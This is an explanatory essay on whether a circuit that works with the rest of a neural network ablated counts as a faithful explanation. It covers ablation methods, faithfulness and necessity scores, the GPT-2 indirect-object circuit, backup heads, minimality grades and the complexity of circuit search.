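# Sufficiency as a criterion for faithful explanation of neural network outputs

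## Circuits, ablation and the two questions a test can ask

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside the network. Researchers often propose a circuit, a small set of the network's thousands of parts, as the explanation of one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The usual evidence is that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it still produces the behaviour after the researchers disable the rest of the network.

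Researchers disagree about how strongly this kind of experiment supports an explanation. Some accept a sufficient circuit as the explanation. Others also want the circuit to be as small as possible, or to be necessary to the network. Still others would prefer a list of every sufficient circuit.

### The network as a graph

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, or small networks of neurons), which transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for each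 token in its vocabulary. The network gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared channel, the "residual stream", through which the components communicate. Every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The stream itself does no processing. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers, and the heads within a layer contribute to that sum independently of one another. A component in a late layer can therefore read what one in an early layer wrote, however many layers lie between them.

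We can therefore draw the network as a graph, with a node for each head and each MLP block and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. The graphs get large quickly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,324 edges for the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models, and 80,581 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version.

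A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of some of its nodes and edges and proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Its complement is everything in the network that is not in the circuit. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, suppress the one that occurs twice and copy the remaining one to the output. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the complement in their study was only the other attention heads.

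### Switching parts off

To ablate a component is to disable it by overwriting its output with something uninformative. It has to be overwritten with some value, since later components will read whatever is there, and three choices are common:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output the component gives on a different input.

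Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, and later components may depend on the average of that output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An ablated head then still indicated that a name belonged in a given position, but no longer which name was repeated.

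Resample ablation needs a corrupted prompt as well as the original, or clean, prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so swapping activations between them disturbs the network's information about the landmark but preserves the information that the sentence is in English and about a location. The choice among the three kinds of ablation can change a circuit's score, sometimes by a lot.

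### Scoring what is left

Once the complement is off, the most common measure of how well the behaviour survives is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("Paris" minus "Rome" in the example above). On the indirect-object task, the intact GPT-2 small averages 3.56. The measure is specific, because a component that raises the logits of every city name equally has no effect on it. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the difference can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they recommend checking the individual logits as well.

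The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the network's whole probability distribution over next tokens before and after the intervention. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the intact and altered networks give to t. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. It reflects all changes from the original behaviour, including unimportant ones.

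Neither number means much by itself, so researchers usually put it on a scale. The formula that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use is now common:

faithfulness score = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Here m is the output measure averaged over a set of inputs, C is the circuit with the rest of the network ablated, M is the full network, and "empty" is the network with everything ablated. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit difference is 4.0 for the full network, 0.5 for the empty one, and 3.3 for the circuit alone. The score is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the empty network and the full one.

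The formula subtracts the fully ablated network's score because that network may still have some ability at the task. Under mean ablation, it loses only what was particular to each input and retains general information about the task, and a circuit should get no credit for performance that comes from this general information. With KL divergence as the measure, m(M) is zero and the formula reduces to one minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence to the fully ablated network's. Some older figures omit the subtraction. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they compared the circuit's logit difference directly with the full network's 3.56, so their figure is not quite the same quantity as a normalised 0.87.

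A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty network, and 1 means that it matches the full network. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits components that work against the correct answer, such as the heads Wang and colleagues found that consistently lower the correct answer's logit. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) leaves scores above 1 as they are and counts a circuit as faithful if it scores at least 85%. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) caps scores at 1, so a circuit that outperforms the full network gets the same score as one that matches it.

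Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, attribute the confusion to two different goals. One is to find the components that help performance, so a higher score is better. The other is to find everything that affects the behaviour, whether it helps or hurts, so the target score is 1 and anything above that counts as an error. They score the two goals separately. The second seems the right goal for explaining what the network does.

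### Does it work alone, and does the output fail without it?

The faithfulness score tests whether the circuit works alone. A second causal question is whether the output fails without it. To test this, the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit is necessary. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, describes its sufficiency test as an inversion of this procedure, ablating everything except the hypothesised circuit.

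Necessity can be put on the same scale:

necessity score = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call this quantity "kill" and report it next to faithfulness, because faithfulness does not measure how much the intact model depends on the circuit. In the invented example, suppose that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.6. The necessity score is then 1.4 / 3.5, or 0.40, so ablating the circuit removes only 40% of the performance, even though the circuit recovers 80% by itself.

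These results are consistent. With the circuit removed, the complement still reaches 2.6, which gives it a faithfulness score of 0.60. The faithfulness scores of the circuit and complement add up to 1.4, so the two must overlap in what they can do. If the total were exactly 1, the circuit's sufficiency and necessity scores would be equal. A total below 1 would mean that the circuit and complement depend on each other.

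Marks and colleagues report the complement's score directly, as a check on completeness, which requires a circuit to include everything the network uses for the behaviour. Under this scheme, a perfect circuit scores 1 and its complement 0. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scores close to 1 on a test of subject–verb agreement, while its complement scores close to 0. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues ablated all of the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, an effect known as self-repair.

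### Restoring a component is a different test

People also describe a second experiment as a test of sufficiency. The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with its value from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and checks whether this restores the answer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and say that it shows whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests necessity.

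A component passes a restoration test much more easily than a test that runs it alone as a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its value from the clean prompt already reflects what the head copied. Testing the neuron as a circuit means ablating everything else, including the head, so "Nobel" isn't copied and the neuron doesn't fire.

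The two experiments also leave the rest of the network in different states. In a restoration experiment, everything downstream of the patch is live and can respond to it, whereas a complement ablation holds the rest of the network at uninformative values. For example, restoring the vectors of all the input tokens turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the input is always "sufficient" in this sense, though nobody would offer it as the mechanism. A successful restoration identifies a cross-section through which all the relevant information passes at some point. The faithfulness score is based on complement ablation, and a high score identifies a route from the input to the output, to the extent that the experimenter ablated everything else.

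### Two copies and an OR

The smallest network in which the two causal questions have different answers has two internal nodes. This version is from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field. The input X is either 0 or 1, and nodes A and B each copy it. The output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1, so the whole network outputs X. Ablating a node sets it to 0.

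With two nodes, A and B, only four runs are possible. Each run is evidence on both questions, because keeping only A is the same as removing B.

| Left running | Ablated | Output | Does what is left work alone? | Does the output fail without what was ablated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | nothing | X | {A,B} passes | (nothing removed) |
| A | B | X | {A} passes | No: B is not necessary |
| B | A | X | {B} passes | No: A is not necessary |
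| nothing | A and B | always 0 | the empty circuit fails | Yes: A and B together are necessary |

Three circuits, {A}, {B} and {A,B}, pass the sufficiency test with a perfect score. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, but removing both breaks the output whenever X is 1. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more pathways are active and each would have produced the output alone. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out {A,B} but leave {A} and {B} tied.

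In an AND gate, unlike an OR gate, neither node works alone, and removing either one breaks the output. Restoration experiments can miss part of such a gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores the inputs of an AND gate one after the other and discards any whose restoration has no effect. Restoring the first input has no effect while the second is still corrupted, so the search discards the first and keeps only half of the gate.

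An interchange intervention can separate the three circuits in the OR network. In this experiment, the input is X = 0, but A is set to 1, the value it would take on the other input. The full network then outputs 1, while the circuit {B}, which has A switched off, wrongly predicts 0. The same intervention on B shows that {A} also fails, so only {A,B} matches the network every time. It helps that the wiring is known in advance. In a large network, the redundant pathways may be active on some inputs and not on others, and *The Dead Salmons* treats the search for interventions that would separate them as an open problem.

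### A faithfulness score is not a faithful explanation

A faithfulness score measures a network's outputs under one particular intervention, while a faithful explanation describes the computation the network actually used. The score may be evidence that an explanation is faithful, but the shared word makes the two easy to confuse. Mueller and colleagues note that even the score is often defined ad hoc. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* states that the standard scores reflect only the model's final performance and do not guarantee that the circuit matches the model's internal computation.

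Someone who finds {A} in the OR network and sees a score of 1.0 might conclude that the network outputs 1 because A copied the input, and so expect the output to vanish when A is disabled, but it doesn't. A colleague who found {B} first would get an equally good score and make the same mistake about B. Wang and colleagues used a similar example, with two identical circuits feeding an OR, to argue that a high score is not enough and that an explanation should include both circuits because the network uses both.

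A circuit can also do well on one test and poorly on a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing also resamples activations inside the circuit wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference.

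## The view that a sufficient circuit is a faithful explanation

There is a good case for accepting a circuit just because it works alone, although the OR network seems to count heavily against doing so. Suppose a circuit gets the same prompt as the full network and gives the same answer with everything else turned off. Every step between the prompt and the answer must then be inside the circuit, so someone who understands its parts understands one complete way of getting from that input to that output. A list of important components doesn't guarantee this, because it may leave out a step that they all depend on.

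The claim is also easy to check, since anyone can run the circuit and compare the outputs without judging whether a story about it sounds plausible. The test also works when a network has a spare route. Disabling the main route may then change very little, and an experimenter who relies on removal will conclude that the main route hardly matters. Complement ablation turns off the spare route along with everything else outside the main one, so the main route is still found sufficient if it can produce the output alone.

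Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* that, for all but the most esoteric purposes, "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves". They want a little more than sufficiency, though, because their search also penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can do the task without it.

### From words to circuits

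Researchers applied this kind of test to text before they applied it to circuits. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets of text that support the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. These snippets are called rationales. A model can also supply a rationale for its own prediction, and the benchmark scores it with two subtractions:

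sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is negative, 85% confident when it sees only the rationale, and 60% confident when it sees only the rest of the text. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A low sufficiency score is good, since it means the model lost little confidence when it saw only the rationale, and a high comprehensiveness score is good. These scores apply to words in the same way that the faithfulness and necessity scores apply to components.

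DeYoung and colleagues say that a rationale should by definition be sufficient, but need not be comprehensive. They also describe models that need no faithfulness score, in which one module selects snippets and a separate module makes the prediction from those snippets alone. They regard the snippets as inherently faithful rationales, because we know by construction which text the second module used. This is the ideal case for the sufficiency view. A circuit test only imitates it, because the full network had all its other components available when it produced the output.

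DeYoung and colleagues were right to treat how to measure faithfulness in ordinary models as an open question. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a way to game both scores with a detector that tells complete texts from cut-down ones. On a set of yes/no questions, this raised one method's combined score from 0.16 to 1.00, while the model's accuracy measure on the task stayed at 58.4.

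A rationale also doesn't explain the computation. It identifies a part of the input that is enough to produce the output, but the whole network still runs on that part. A circuit test keeps the whole input and removes parts of the network instead.

### The indirect-object circuit in full

The study of indirect object identification (IOI) by Wang and colleagues shows how much else researchers can find along with a sufficient circuit. They generated sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time and gives it an average probability of 49%.

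Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with different names, but only along the paths to components they had already identified. If this changed the logit difference a lot, they added the head and studied what it attends to. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example sentence |
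|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first one |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend directly to the first one and write down its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", collect this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
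| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are disabled |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Three are name movers, two are negative name movers, four are S-inhibition heads, eight are backups, and nine belong to the other three classes. Wang and colleagues instead count each head separately at each token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these head–position pairs.

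To test the circuit alone, they replaced the nodes outside it with the three-name averages described earlier. Averages over the original sentences would have given the circuit too much help by preserving the information that a name is repeated, since every original sentence repeats one. They also averaged each template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

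With these replacements, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

The study also has evidence about what the parts do. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also tested a prediction of the account. If the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", that mentions Mary a second time before John gives her anything, and GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit,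 but the prediction still held on new inputs, and no one could have derived it from the faithfulness score.

Sufficiency gives no reason to prefer the 26 heads to a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers, which came within 0.1 of the full network. Wang and colleagues prefer the 26 heads because the smaller circuit fails their completeness test more easily. The 26 heads were also tested with the MLP blocks running, and GPT-2 small can't do the task at all when every MLP block after the first layer is disabled.

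### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backups by accident when they disabled all three name movers to make sure they hadn't missed any copies. This produced the drop of only 5% mentioned earlier, and other heads were now writing the name to the output. They examined how the eight with the most direct influence behave in the intact network. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the subject, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

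They guessed that dropout had caused this. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network, so it favors networks that still work when parts are damaged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

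McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The first converts the layer's output directly into logits, which shows how much the layer itself contributes to the top answer. The second is the drop in that answer's logit when they ablate the layer. The second was smaller for most layers and prompts, although we would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also removes input that later layers may use. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect is strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

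A removal test can understate a layer's contribution when later layers compensate for its loss. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the correct answer's logit. If later layers restore 7 after it is ablated, the experimenter records a drop of 3. Ablating a layer that adds 3 and has no backup would produce the same drop. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect is not evidence that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. They add that compensation is usually incomplete, so removal still gives some signal.

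Their toy model takes the problem to its limit. The input is u, a component x copies it, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

If u is 3, then x is 3, f is 0 and the output is 3. If the experimenter sets x to 0, the backup f responds to the mismatch by becoming 3, so the output is still 3. By the removal test, x does nothing, although it supplied the entire output of the intact network. In the sufficiency test, the experimenter switches f off and leaves x running. The output is still 3, so x passes.

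### Why some researchers demand a sheaf

The IOI circuit worked "alone" only in the sense that the other heads' activations were replaced with averages. Yu and colleagues think this makes the test too easy. They ask for a sheaf, a circuit that still does the task when every connection outside it is set to zero.

Their reason is that a replaced activation may still carry information about the task. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the work, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the replacements and the originals, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. On the IOI task, the similarity was 0.94 when the replacements were averages, 0.996 when they came from a corrupted prompt, and only 0.60 when they came from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that circuits tested in this way may be relying on the parts that are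 supposed to be off.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A corrupted prompt shares almost all its words with the original, so we should expect most of each vector to stay the same, and the small part that changes may be the part that identifies the name. But the similarity does show how much of the network's normal activity continues in the background. If the aim is to find a mechanism that someone could extract and study as a unit, the account is incomplete without that background activity.

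Yu and colleagues' search method, DiscoGP, learns which edges and which individual weights to keep. It adjusts these choices to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

total = fidelity penalty + λ₁ × completeness penalty + λ₂ × sparsity penalty

The fidelity penalty is high when the sheaf gives a low probability to the full network's answer. The completeness penalty is high when the complement does better than guessing, and the sparsity penalty rises with the number of parts kept. The two λ's weight the completeness and sparsity penalties.

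On IOI, the resulting sheaf chose the right name 100% of the time with 1.8% of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.0% of its edges. Its complement was right 49% of the time, about chance. ACDC, an earlier automated method that removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal matters enough, produced a circuit with 2.5% of the edges that scored 52% when everything else was set to zero. On questions about facts, the averages were 93% and 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACDC, which is meant to find the most important connections. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this difference in aims and conclude from it that a collection of important parts need not be a working mechanism, which seems right.

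Yu and colleagues also merged pairs of sheaves for six grammar tasks by keeping every part in either one, and the merged sheaves still scored between 80% and 100% on each task. This is some evidence that the researchers had found reusable units.

The standard objection to setting parts to zero is that it puts the network in a state it never normally enters, and Wang and colleagues had found the results noisy. In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues reply that the noise came from circuits with missing parts. Their own IOI circuit included every MLP block and more early-layer heads than previous circuits. That fits with the failure of GPT-2 small when its MLP blocks are off. However, a sheaf also has to make up for any constant signals that the zeros removed, so some of its parts may only keep the network running and have little to do with choosing a name.

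The method has since spread beyond text. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses DiscoGP on speech models.

### Circuits made of single neurons

A sufficient circuit is more useful as an explanation if its parts are small enough to describe. An MLP block has thousands of neurons that may do unrelated things. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that DiscoGP removes practically no whole neurons, while the paper's own method removes most of them and leaves a circuit that still does well on the tasks.

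In 2026, Arora and colleagues obtained the near-perfect scores already mentioned with about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top ones on 40 new pairs, replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages.

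Many researchers had expected individual neurons to be too muddled to yield small circuits, and had trained separate networks called sparse autoencoders to re-express a model's activations as cleaner features. Arora and colleagues got circuits just as small without them. Much of the improvement came from using the activations of the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from the neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

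These circuits are made of MLP neurons and depend on the model's attention heads to keep running, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' circuit. The score also falls when the circuit has to specify its connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. That is too many edges to follow by eye, although a list of 200 neurons is short enough to read through.

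Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fall into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested the groups by steering, which means scaling the neurons' activations up or down. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". This is good evidence about what the groups do, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons could answer the question alone. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

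### What the OR network costs this view

Accepting a sufficient circuit as an explanation means giving up some of what people usually expect an explanation to provide. In the OR network, a perfect score for {A} doesn't show that the output depends on A or that the network has no other route to the output, and it gives no reason to choose {A} over {B}.

The natural reply is that an explanation may state one sufficient cause among several. If two lamps light a desk and either is bright enough to read by, "the left lamp is on" is a fair answer to why there is enough light. The mistake would be to call the left lamp the only reason. ERASER likewise allows a text to have more than one sufficient rationale, as when a review contains two damning sentences. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) take this position on circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, having found two IOI sheaves with an overlap of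 only 4.1%. They consider a sheaf meaningful and causally relevant, but one of many valid realisations of the task, and they say researchers should stop presenting it as the mechanism.

This seems a good answer for the OR network, where A and B are both active and each is a sufficient cause. It is less convincing for backups. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, f also passes the sufficiency test because it produces the whole output by itself when x is zero, yet it contributes nothing in the intact network. In a real example, the IOI task, GPT-2 small keeps 95% of its logit difference without its three name movers, so a circuit made of everything else would pass comfortably. An explanation based on that circuit would have the backup heads copying "Mary" to the output, which they don't normally do. To call a circuit one of the causes of an output, we also need to know that its parts were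 doing the same work when the whole network was running, and complement ablation doesn't test that.

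## The view that only a minimal sufficient circuit explains

The whole network always passes a sufficiency test, because there is nothing outside it to ablate. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call it a trivial sufficient circuit. Adding a hundred parts that do nothing may also leave a good circuit's score unchanged. Sufficiency therefore needs some limit on size. On this view, a circuit explains a behaviour only if it can produce the behaviour on its own and has no parts it could do without.

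A minimal circuit is shorter to read, and every part of it is needed, since removing any one makes the circuit fail. On this view, the smaller circuit without backup or negative name movers is a better explanation of the indirect-object task than the circuit of 26 heads.

### Four grades of minimality

"Nothing it could do without" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades, from weakest to strongest:

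- A sufficient circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail.
- It is subset-minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is sufficient, so that removing any group of components makes it fail.
- It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Researchers who ask for minimality often mean that every component of the circuit must be necessary. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), for example, express minimality as a check for this in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*.

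Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a toy network to distinguish the grades. It has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. That leaves v₁, and the network outputs x₂. Many smaller circuits also output x₂, and they meet different grades:

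| Circuit | Strongest grade it meets | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal: it fails without v₁ | It still works without v₆ |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Locally minimal | It still works without v₂ and v₃ together |
| {v₂, v₄} | Subset-minimal | {v₁} is smaller, though not inside it |
| {v₁} | Cardinally minimal | |

The pair {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Three other pairs work the same way, so five circuits in this small network are subset-minimal. Only one of them meets the strongest grade of minimality.

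### What greedy pruning finds

Many automated searches begin with the full network and prune it greedily. The program ablates the components one at a time in a fixed order and restores a component only if the remaining circuit fails the test.

In the toy network, this procedure removes only v₆, because removing any one of the other five components changes the output. It therefore returns all five and never reaches {v₁}, whatever order it uses. Hadad and colleagues use pairs of components that cancel each other out to prove that greedy pruning fails in this way on infinitely many networks.

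The search's guarantee depends on how many tests the researcher can run. A single pass is sure to visit a quasi-minimal circuit. To guarantee local minimality, the program has to repeat the passes until one removes nothing, because removing one component can make it possible to remove another. A binary search uses fewer tests but guarantees only quasi-minimality. It lines up the components and removes a block from the front, then enlarges the block if the rest passes and shrinks it if the rest fails, until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. For the 80,581 edges of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the binary search needs about 17 tests, a single pass needs 80,581, and repeated passes could need up to 3.2 billion.

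If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, a single pass of greedy pruning returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose a smaller circuit inside the result also passed. It would lack some component of the result. When the program tried removing that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still running, so by monotonicity the test would have passed and the program would have left the component off, which contradicts its being in the result.

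The XOR network violates this condition, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. Ordinary faithfulness tests can violate it too, because adding a negative name mover to a circuit that barely passes could push its score below the threshold.

Even with a monotonic test, the order of pruning determines which of two interchangeable components stays in the circuit. In the OR network from the first section, the program removes whichever of A and B it tests first and then must keep the other. Hadad and colleagues prune from the last layer to the first, and in index order within a layer. If two neurons in a layer were exact copies, their method would remove the one with the lower index, although the numbering is unrelated to what the neurons compute.

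### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Better algorithms can't fully solve this problem, at least in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues studied standalone MLPs and asked whether a given network contains a sufficient circuit of at most a given size. The question is NP-complete when the circuit has to match the network on one known input. A program can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Such an algorithm would also solve thousands of other problems for which no comparably fast algorithm is known.

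If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the question is complete for a harder class, Σ₂ᵖ. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that finding a minimum sufficient reason for an MLP's output is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A sufficient reason is a set of an input's features that fixes the output whatever the other features are, and a minimum sufficient reason is the smallest such set. In the paper's example, a journal's automatic system rejects a submission because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easy for a perceptron, which has no hidden layers.

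Problems in this class contain one search inside another. We search for a small set of features that fixes the output, and to check each candidate set, we search for a way of filling in the other features that changes the output. For an MLP, checking even one set is hard. If there are 100 yes/no features and the proposed set has 10, there are 2⁹⁰ (more than 10²⁷) ways to fill in the others, and the set fails if any one of them changes the output. In practice, nobody can count on a program to return the smallest set for a large network. SAT solvers handle many NP-complete problems well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for circuit problems on a single input, but they can't efficiently translate the version for all inputs into a single problem for a solver.

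Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of it, and the problem stays hard for shallow networks. Quasi-minimal circuits, which have at least one essential part and an unknown number of unnecessary ones, are easy to find for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC, the edge-removal method. It runs too quickly to be solving the hard problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

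These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. At the least, a researcher who calls a circuit "minimal" should state which grade of minimality the search guarantees.

### Proofs for small networks

A circuit can also be minimal on the tested inputs but too small for others. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example with input features. A classifier reads digits from 16 image blocks, each of which takes one of four values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks are enough to preserve every prediction, but on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, the minimum is 15.

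Hadad and colleagues address the same problem for circuits by proving that a circuit matches the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Each region contains every image whose pixels differ by at most a small amount from one of a few chosen images, usually three from the same class. The researchers join the network to a copy of itself in which only the circuit is active, and feed both the same image. A verification program called α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between their outputs over the whole region. It calculates with ranges of values, so it can cover infinitely many images at once. During pruning, a component stays off only if the proof still succeeds without it.

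They compared these certified circuits with circuits from ordinary greedy pruning, which tests only the chosen images. They used zero ablation for both, on four small vision networks:

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Average size, ordinary | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
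| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Ordinary pruning took less than a second, but most of the circuits it produced failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits all worked throughout the region and had only a few more parts.

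A second certificate covers the values that replace the components outside the circuit. The input image stays fixed, while the ablated components may take any values they would have for any image in a given region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this check between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the network. The certified circuits always passed, but on CIFAR-10, under a tight limit on how far the output could move, they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters (91%), so they hardly simplified the network.

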